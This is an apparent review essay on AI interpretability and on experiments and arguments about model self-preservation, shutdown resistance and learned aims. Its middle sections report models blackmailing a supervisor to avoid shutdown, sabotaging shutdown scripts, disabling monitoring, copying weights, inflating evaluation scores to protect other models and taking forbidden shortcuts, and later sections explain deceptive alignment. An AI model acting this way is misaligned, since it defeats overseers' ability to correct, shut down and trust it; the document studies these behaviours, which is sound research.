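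Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the emotion directions may have become useful to the chatbot, rather than just being left over from pretraining. As with the flattery directions in OLMo 3, researchers cannot settle this by steering and would need to run a prevention test during post-training.

According to Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, it is also debatable whether neuroscientists can learn about the brain's emotional computations by studying emotions in a language model. The lab sees more value in practising on a system whose every component can be inspected, although nobody yet understands how the components work together.

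### A global workspace

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work separately and without our awareness. When one piece of information becomes important, the brain broadcasts it to all of them through a *global workspace*. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Neuroscientists later developed his proposal into one of the main theories of consciousness.

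A team at Anthropic searched for something similar in Claude, and reports the results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The team started with the ability to report. For each token in the vocabulary, it looked for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later. It did this by calculating the average effect of a small change in an intermediate layer on the final layer:

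$$J_\ell = \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates a general readiness to produce a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. The team calls the part of the activations built from a few of these word directions the *J-space*. About 25 directions are usually active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

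One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model's direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers. When researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

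The team also tested whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well. They extracted representations of the unspoken concept by another method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it was much smaller than the outside part. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

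Many other tasks do not depend on the J-space. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, when the model is only breaking lines, the character count does not appear in the J-space, and changing the J-space does not affect the breaks. When someone asks how long a line is, the count does appear there, and swapping it changes the answer.

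The team also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, the model almost completely failed at questions with an unspoken intermediate step, and became much worse at summarising and at decoding shift ciphers. It could still recognise the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Its performance at mathematics fell less when it could write out its steps, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of what the workspace does.

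These results make the evidence for a human-like causal role stronger for the J-space than for the emotion directions. They show only a functional similarity, and the team takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The team also does not claim that Claude has the whole architecture the theory describes. Signals in the brain run back and forth between regions and can keep a thought active, while signals in Claude pass through the layers once for each token. Claude can also access its earlier activations, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.

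Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes responses from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, and Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who reproduced some of the findings in a model with published weights. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they list several differences from the brain.

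People can hold about three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25, but many of the 25 words describe the same idea. When the team gave Claude lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

The team also tested for *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. They blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this looks like an all-or-nothing choice, but are not yet sure that Claude's limits resemble those of people. They also stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

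Some of the similarities have simpler explanations. When the team told Claude to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than when it was not mentioned. People told not to think of a white bear also have trouble avoiding the thought. But merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the effect in Claude may not require anything like the human effort to suppress a thought.

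### Copying or convergence in the workspace

The Anthropic team thinks Claude developed a workspace because it faced the same problem as the brain. It argues that a common format lets a model store an intermediate result once and use it in many ways, and that the workspace is therefore "a solution that learning systems converge on" under the right pressures. The J-space is present before post-training, so text prediction alone is enough to produce it. Post-training adds the chatbot's point of view, so warnings about a dangerous dose appear while the model is still processing the user's message.

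Dehaene and Naccache hold that the human workspace evolved to connect specialised processors that would otherwise work in isolation. The Anthropic team did not find clearly separate processors of this kind in Claude. The brain and Claude do both need to pass a result to whichever operation comes next. That shared need may be the more important part of the problem, but the likeness is looser than the name "global workspace" suggests.

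Claude is also weaker evidence of convergence because it is not an independent case. The octopus's eye is good evidence because no information about eyes passed from vertebrates to octopuses. Claude, by contrast, learned from billions of sentences by people who had workspaces, and much of that writing records deliberate reasoning in verbal steps. No sentence describes the J-space, so Claude did not copy it directly. But training on this text may have favoured the J-space, since reasoning in similar steps helps a model predict how people reason.

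Directions in the J-space correspond to words partly because the method searched for words. The Anthropic team suggests that words may also have a special status in Claude because a language model can act only by producing them. If so, a model that generates images should develop a visual part of its workspace, which researchers could look for.

Claude's descriptions of experience also depend on the J-space. When the team removed the most active directions in the first third of the layers where the J-space operates, Claude described its own stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language. It did the same when asked to describe a person who had just opened a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. This suggests that the J-space supports a general ability to write about experience, which Claude could have learned from human authors. The change in its self-descriptions is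 therefore not good evidence that they report an experience of its own.

Training a network on sequences that no person wrote, such as the records of a simulated world, would separate copying from convergence more directly. Predicting the sequences would need to take several steps of inference, with each result available for many different uses. If a workspace still formed, the need for this kind of inference would be enough to explain it. If a workspace formed only when the network learned from human writing, Claude's workspace would be more a result of copying the people who wrote its training text.

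## Self-preservation as a test of the rival explanations

Natural selection explains why animals avoid death. In some experiments, language models have also acted to prevent their own shutdown, although no model descends from ancestors that escaped predators. The rival explanations of model behaviour differ on when models should do this, so self-preservation is a good test of them.

### Four explanations

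A model might resist shutdown because training gave it a drive to keep running. If training rewards finished tasks, it could strengthen a general habit of avoiding interruptions in any task. Or the model might have learned the pattern from human text, in which people fight for their lives and fictional computers plead not to be switched off. It might also reason that it can't finish an assigned task once it is off, without valuing survival for its own sake. Finally, it might have misread its instructions, or the test might have steered it towards resistance.

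| Explanation | If the goal changes | If the wording changes | If the training stage changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive built by training | Resistance continues after the task is finished | Clear orders may outweigh the drive, but a threat to the model itself strengthens resistance | Weak or absent in the base model, stronger after the training that rewards it |
| Pattern from human text | Little change | Large changes with the character the model plays and the kind of story | Already present in the base model |
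| Reasoning from an assigned goal | Resistance stops once shutdown no longer interferes with the goal | Resistance falls if the orders rank shutdown above the task | Stronger as training makes models better at pursuing goals |
| Misread instruction or artefact of the test | Resistance stops once the task and the order to stop no longer conflict | Clear orders end it, and a threat to the model makes no difference | Weaker as models get better at interpreting orders |

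The last two explanations are hard to separate because both attribute resistance to a conflict between the task and the order to stop. They differ on whether the model understood what people wanted.

### Staying on as a means to an end

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists the four subgoals that Omohundro expected of a rational machine with almost any goal: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from changes, gathering resources, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. Even a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off during a game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that very different final goals make the same few intermediate steps useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched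 off.

The core of the argument fits in one line. Suppose that people will switch an agent off with probability $g$ if it does nothing, and with a lower probability $f$ if it interferes. Let $V$ be how much better its goals would fare if it stayed on, and let $c$ be what interference costs by its own standards, for instance because obedience is also one of its goals. Interference then serves its goals if

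$$(g-f)\,V > c .$$

If $g$ is 0.9, $f$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 10, the left side is 8. An agent with a disobedience penalty of 5 will interfere, but one with a penalty of 20 will not. Once the task is complete, $V$ is zero and the agent has no reason to interfere.

Much of the philosophical dispute is about $c$. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that in effect sets $c$ to zero. Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent cares only about what happens after the shutdown button is or isn't pressed, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and cause it if it expects to do worse.

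Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, so it won't necessarily pursue survival just because survival is useful for one of them. His dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it finds in the street, but drops it when he asks.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a different objection: a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start amassing resources and making sure that nobody can interfere. She concludes that the argument rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. But the same person would open a closed kitchen door, and an agent that gave up at every closed door would be useless. Chin describes the danger as confusing obstacles that an agent should overcome with human orders that it should not. Researchers can test whether real models make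 this mistake.

### Hinton's evidence

In a lecture in London in July 2025, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. He concluded that it really did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine compared this story with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Researchers had told the chatbot to pursue a goal at any cost, and a fictional company email had described the planned replacement and a way for the chatbot to copy itself.

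When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he said he had relied on a paragraph in the *system card* for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. He added that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is Omohundro's argument, and it is weaker than the claim in the lecture. The transcripts are compatible with the argument, because the model had an overriding goal, but they are not evidence that the model valued its own existence.

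In Apollo's tests of OpenAI's o1, the goal made a large difference to the model's behaviour. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when it had a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1% without one. It tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs with such a goal. Apollo presented these as tests of what the model could do, not of what it usually does.

Quanta Magazine's rebuttal does not address the best-known scenario from the Claude 4 system card. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, and most of them resorted to blackmail, spying or something similar once the researchers removed the less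 harmful options.

Misunderstanding can't fully explain this result, because an explicit order not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. However, the models had few other choices, and the email plot resembles a thriller. Claude blackmailed more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious test, but it could still have been playing a character in a thriller, who would also treat the situation as real.

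Later work at Google DeepMind again suggests that the goal explains the behaviour. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the DeepMind researchers traced earlier results of this kind largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk of sabotage or scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing.

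Anthropic has since reduced the blackmail by further training. Chin reports that training on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. These results and the experiments that altered pretraining data fit the text explanation, but the further training could also have taught Claude to give more weight to obedience. Chin thinks the same underlying motive will reappear in other forms and cites other misbehaviour that Anthropic found, but some of it, such as helping a user commit fraud, has no clear connection with protecting the model or its goals.

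### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested shutdown more directly. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when told to allow it.

In a larger Palisade study of 13 models, described by Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the model was told that the instruction took priority over everything else. Chin gives a figure of about 90% for Grok 4 even under strengthened instructions. The discrepancy may be because Palisade varied the position of the instruction as well as its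 wording.

The results became part of a public argument about survival drives. In *AI Godfather Warns That It’s Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, Landymore quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. Landymore thinks patterns in training data and poor instruction-following are more likely causes. According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may teach models to work around obstacles, because it mainly rewards the right final answer.

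Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined the maths scenario by changing one thing at a time. The team counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, which is a stricter test than Palisade's. These were the results over 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
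| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In many of the other 93% of runs in the first version, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which is not sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%.

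Gemini's written reasoning suggests why the original version produced so much resistance. It included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs, and in 89% of the runs that failed despite advance notice. One investigator compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

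A commenter on the post objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong diagnosis. The model may have seen that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and given more weight to an explicit order once it had one. On this reading, the new instruction raised $c$ in the inequality above but left the reasoning intact. An investigator replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it would interfere with the task at hand, or because it has learned through reinforcement learning to preserve itself in general. He thinks the experiment is fully consistent with the narrower claim but is no evidence for the general one.

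That seems right, though Google DeepMind's experiment could have missed a weak general drive. Palisade found more resistance when it told models they would never run again. Google DeepMind added its threat of deletion only after clear instructions had already raised compliance to 100%, so the results might not have revealed a small preference for survival. A better test would add the threat to the version with 84% compliance.

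### Energy, attack and death in a simulation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by language models on a 30-by-30 grid and, in most experiments, gave them no task. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

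When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. In a harsher experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran this second experiment with eight models, then repeated it with an added sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Runs with an attack | Runs with sharing | Attacks with "game" wording | Sharing with "game" wording |
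|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

In another experiment, each agent was told to fetch treasure, and in one version the route led through poison that would soon kill the agent. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in every run when the route was safe, but in only 33.3% of runs when it led through poison. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 50% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every run, with or without poison.

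Masumori and Ikegami say the models inherited the behaviour from human writing, which they describe as "permeated with survival-oriented reasoning patterns". They also call the results evidence of genuine survival instincts, citing the fall in GPT-4o's attacks under the "game" wording. They interpret this fall to mean that GPT-4o attacked when it took the danger as real rather than as part of a game.

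The data are thin for such a strong conclusion. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which would fit six runs per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which contradicts the paper's claim that larger models consistently attacked more.

The design also contains cues to survive. The rules mention energy, death and killing, and the prompt asks for the agent's thoughts and feelings. Staying alive is the usual aim in games and stories with such rules, so a model that was writing a plausible continuation of the scene would look for food. Avoiding the poison might even have helped with the task, because agents that entered it got only about half as far north as agents on the safe route. It is hard to explain the differences between models by human text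 alone, since all eight presumably learned from plenty of it. Post-training probably helped determine whether an agent shared or attacked.

### Replacement and ordinary office work

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once as its proposed successor. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when in that role, but replacing it when in the role of the successor.

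The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. In the role of the current system, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed as negligible in the role of the successor. Their decisions as the successor were closer to those of a model with no stake in the outcome, so most of the inconsistency came from their decisions as the current system.

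A misread order to shut down can't explain this, because the scenario contains no such order. The idea that models protect themselves because they work out that survival serves their assigned goals also fits poorly. More reasoning should then make them protect themselves more, but gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. But more reasoning might also help a model notice the test, and telling one reasoning model that this was an evaluation lowered its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%.

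The results best fit the explanation that the models played the characters they were given. The same weights and scores produced opposite advice in the two roles, and employees in human writing often find reasons not to be replaced. When Migliarini and colleagues described the successor as a refined version of the current system, the rate fell by 8.7 points in one model and 16.5 in another. People also tend to accept an heir more readily than a rival. But an agent with a goal would also have less reason to object to a successor that pursued the same goal, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

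A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. With real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid dramatic stories by giving ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to finish an analysis before its virtual machine shut down, and could tamper with the controls to keep the machine running. Other shortcuts involved taking another team's budget or using an account with more privileges.

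The ten models took a forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, with a combined rate of about 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved procedure could not succeed and only the shortcut would work. Neither telling the models that success was critical nor using existential language had a comparable effect. This is what we would expect if the models were reasoning from an assigned goal, since a shortcut is most useful when nothing else works. If they had a survival drive, the existential language should have had a larger effect. However, few of the tasks involved anything like self-preservation, so the study is mainly evidence about shortcuts in general.

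### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study from the University of California, is the hardest to explain as *reasoning from an assigned goal*. The study gave a model the task of evaluating another AI system or managing the files that stored that system's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other system would shut down or lose its weights. Nobody asked the model to prevent this, but all eight models tested sometimes did, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the weights elsewhere.

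Kahn reports that in 99.7% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another system it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied such a system's weights in up to 97% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, and argued that the shutdown was unethical. Models also protected uncooperative systems, though less strongly. Gemini 3 Pro was also more likely to protect itself when another system was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs, compared with 1% when alone.

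The assigned goal does not explain this behaviour, because protecting the other system meant doing the assigned job badly. According to Dawn Song, who led the research, the prompts also contained no language stressing the goal's importance. A drive for self-preservation would not directly explain it either, since the model itself was not at risk.

The researchers do not know the cause. Kahn reports that their suggestions include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps solidarity among AI systems. In Claude's case, Anthropic's training document may contribute. It states that the company will try to preserve the weights of retired models, which could suggest that deletion should be avoided.

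Song had not yet tested whether models would do the same for people. In a later replication, four models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI system from shutdown. That makes special loyalty to other AI systems unlikely. The result fits the explanation from human text, because people often write sympathetically about colleagues in trouble, and it fits the explanation from safety training equally well.

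### Boudry on HAL 9000

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and later says it is afraid. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), Boudry says he thinks such stories project animal instincts onto machines. As in his work with Friederich, he compares AI development to domestication and expects a self-preservation instinct to arise only from blind natural selection.

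The best reply, from the reader who questioned Google DeepMind's diagnosis, is that a model can work out in each new session that staying on helps with its task, without needing an instinct, a lasting goal or even a sense of itself. If developers select models for success at long tasks, they also favour models that foresee and remove obstacles. Removing obstacles is part of what makes an AI agent useful, so it is harder to select against than aggression in dogs, which breeders could reduce without making the dogs worse at fetching sticks.

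This reply refutes the claim that only blind selection can produce self-preserving behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour will be hard to control. The investigator who answered the reader argues that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can include a rule that shutdown always comes first. The reader doubts that such rules will cover every harmful step a more capable model might find useful. The rule worked almost completely in the maths tests, but there the model had only one way to resist, and it was obvious.

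### The explanations that remain

A strong, general drive to survive is no longer plausible for the models Google DeepMind tested. They complied with shutdown once they had finished their work, and when the orders were clear, they complied even when they would then be deleted. They may still have a weak drive to survive, and other models may have a stronger one.

Misread instructions explain part of the maths results, but not why blackmail continued after an explicit ban or why the advice changed when roles were reversed. Reasoning from an assigned goal explains the maths and office tasks well. Patterns from human text and habits from safety training most likely explain the protection of other systems. "Self-preservation" therefore seems to cover several behaviours with different causes, much as "sycophancy" does.

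Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by following one model through its training. OLMo 3 would suit this because its developers published snapshots from several stages. The replication with human employees also tested three post-training snapshots of a small OLMo 3 model. The overall rate of protective misbehaviour stayed between about 15% and 18%, while copying weights became rarer and pretending to comply became more common. But the base model could not use the tools in the test, so the result does not show whether the tendency existed before post-training.

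A fairer comparison would give every snapshot the same unfinished scenes as plain text and measure the probability of continuations in which the target of removal resists. The scenes should vary whether the task is finished and whether the target is the model itself, another AI system, a person or a spreadsheet program. If resistance already appears in the base model's continuations for every target except the spreadsheet, human text is the likely source. If resistance first appears after reinforcement learning, and only when the task is unfinished, reasoning from the goal is more likely. A drive built by training should also appear late, but produce resistance even when the task is finished.

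Researchers could then repeat the same reinforcement learning, except that they would interrupt some tasks and reward the model for stopping. If the original training had built a general habit of avoiding interruptions, the new model should accept shutdown more readily even in tasks unlike those it trained on. If the model's willingness to protect another system came from human writing, the change should affect that willingness much less.

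## What the analogy says about the aims a model learns

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people try to leave as many as they can. They pursue food, sex and status, and many use contraception. Some AI researchers conclude that a trained system may likewise learn aims that differ from what its training rewarded. Their concern applies to aims of every kind, including self-preservation.

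*The Evolution Argument Sucks* reduces the reasoning to three steps before attacking it:

1. Evolution is analogous to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.
2. People do not want to minimise the loss in their own case.
3. AI systems will therefore not want to minimise the loss in theirs.

The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, though it grants that the argument can be restated without assuming it has any. A bigger problem is that human evolution is a single case, which shows that a mismatch can happen but not how often to expect one. The more careful versions of the argument therefore include reasons why training would tend to miss its target.

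### Training sees only behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose from what it pursues. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't pursue anything. They reserve the word *optimiser* for a system that searches through actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it produces might be one too. If it is, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below", and gradient descent the *base optimiser*.

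In human evolution, natural selection was the base optimiser and brains are the mesa-optimisers. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that selection built into them. People can plan, so they can do things that no ancestor did. Their plans serve their own objectives, so they may, for example, decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship between the two objectives as follows:

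$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathrm{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathrm{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Training searches for the weights $\theta$ whose behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the training objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The network selects that behaviour using its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Since $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the score only through behaviour, training cannot distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same actions.

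Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the two agents go to different places. Both can still navigate the mazes well, so the skill carries over even if an agent has learned the wrong aim.

This explains why a wrong aim could survive training. Hubinger and colleagues explain why one might be likely by pointing out that a stand-in for the real target is often easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Early humans could also see and taste food but had no way to observe DNA, so they could have cared about their genes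 only if they had been born with a model of them.

That last reason applies much less to language models, because a chatbot's training text contains a great deal about what people want from assistants. Hubinger and colleagues say that evolution seems to differ from machine learning in this respect. They describe the comparison with evolution as only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. Their other arguments do not depend on it.

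One of those arguments concerns a system that knows what its training rewards. In a simple example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will act five times, and developers can change it only after the first two. If it goes to B on its first action, they change its aim, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. For this to happen, the agent must have an aim that extends beyond the next update, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of being changed to end.

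*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the argument to next-word prediction, since a flexible model that must give good outputs for many different inputs may do better by planning than by memorising an answer to each. It is a separate question whether today's language models are mesa-optimisers in the strict sense. Researchers have found directions in their activations for emotions and character traits, but influencing choices is not enough to make a direction an objective that the model uses to search among options.

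### Squirrels, taste buds and flattery

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the supplement, begins with squirrels. Selection favoured squirrels with an urge to hide nuts, rather than an understanding of winter and a desire for descendants, because squirrels had to survive winter long before any of them could understand it. Similarly, selection linked sweetness to pleasure in humans because this was easier than building in a concept of nutrition, and the link worked well until people could make sweets cheaply.

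Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever improves the score soonest. Their example from language models is flattery. Training data does not clearly distinguish what is good for users from what makes them click thumbs-up, and they believe chatbots have acquired something like a basic urge to flatter. This goes badly wrong when a user is on the edge of psychosis.

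The earlier evidence on sycophancy supports part of this, since user feedback probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. But calling sycophancy an "urge" implies one stable motive, whereas it covers more than one trait, and some of it seems to arise without any direct reward for flattery.

Plenty of people do want children, which is an obvious objection to the evolution story. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that sperm banks have to pay their donors, that most tyrants did not try to father thousands of children, and that birth rates are falling. They also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with different machinery, without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would eventually accept it. If so, parents want children and families, and passing on their genes matters to them only as long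 as it is part of having children.

The reply is convincing about genes, but it also shows that the stand-in survived an enormous change of circumstances fairly well, since parents in rich countries still love their children. A developer who wanted a model to care about its users would be quite pleased with a similar result. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a powerful AI with such an aim would pursue some distorted version of kindness, as far from what people intend as a child without DNA is from genetic fitness. The thought experiment about parents does not establish this further prediction.

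Artificial sweeteners, another example in the debate, are also ambiguous. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that a sweet tooth became a threat to health and fertility once food was plentiful. Sucralose, which tastes sweet without the calories, brings people closer to what selection favoured. Whether an invention counts as a departure from the original target depends on the circumstances used for comparison.

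### The differences that Yudkowsky and Soares accept

Critics sometimes write as though defenders of the analogy had overlooked how natural selection differs from gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this at length in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Three of their differences are easy to set side by side:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Surviving and finding mates among other hunter-gatherers | Imitating human text and solving artificial problems |
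| What changes | A genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, which then builds a brain | Every weight in the network, directly |
| What it can learn in one step | A handful of bits per generation | A separate adjustment to each of billions of weights |

Yudkowsky and Soares add a fourth difference, the length of a chain of computation. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers with about four operations each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row for each token. Their self-described "wild guess" is that such models are mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. They note that reasoning models take longer chains of steps by writing them out and reading them back.

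In their view, these differences make it even less likely that a model will share human values. Seeming friendly helped our ancestors, but the genome was too small to hold detailed instructions for faking it. Genes that made people truly friendly were a simpler way to get the same benefit. Gradient descent can encode a vast number of conversational patterns in a network, which makes real friendliness less necessary. A network can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming loyal, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

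The same difference also weakens their argument about squirrels. If evolution produced crude stand-ins because the genome had no room for complex concepts, a process with much more room might fit a complex target better. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues roughly this. It accepts Yudkowsky's older point that it was almost impossible for an evolved animal to pursue genetic fitness exactly, because no genome contains that concept, which took people thousands of years to develop. But it holds that gradient descent is far better than evolution at instilling such concepts.

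Selection also needs variation. If no ancestor had a concept of genetic fitness, none could have valued it more than others did, so selection could not have favoured valuing it. A chatbot, by contrast, gets some concept of helpfulness from pretraining, before anyone rewards it for helping. But pretraining also gives it a concept of pleasing a rater, so training could teach it to aim for either.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that evolution was under pressure to compress the brain's structure because it had to be encoded in a small genome, and that this may have favoured a compact general planner over a long list of habits. Gradient descent sets the weights directly, so it doesn't have this constraint. A language model may therefore be less likely than an animal to have a single aim of its own, and more likely to have many local habits that fit no aim very well.

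### Genes that build a learner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) argues that the closest parallel to gradient descent is learning in one brain during one lifetime, rather than natural selection. Natural selection adjusted genes, the genes built a brain that learns from reward and prediction errors, and each brain then learned its own habits and values. Gradient descent works directly on the network that produces the behaviour.

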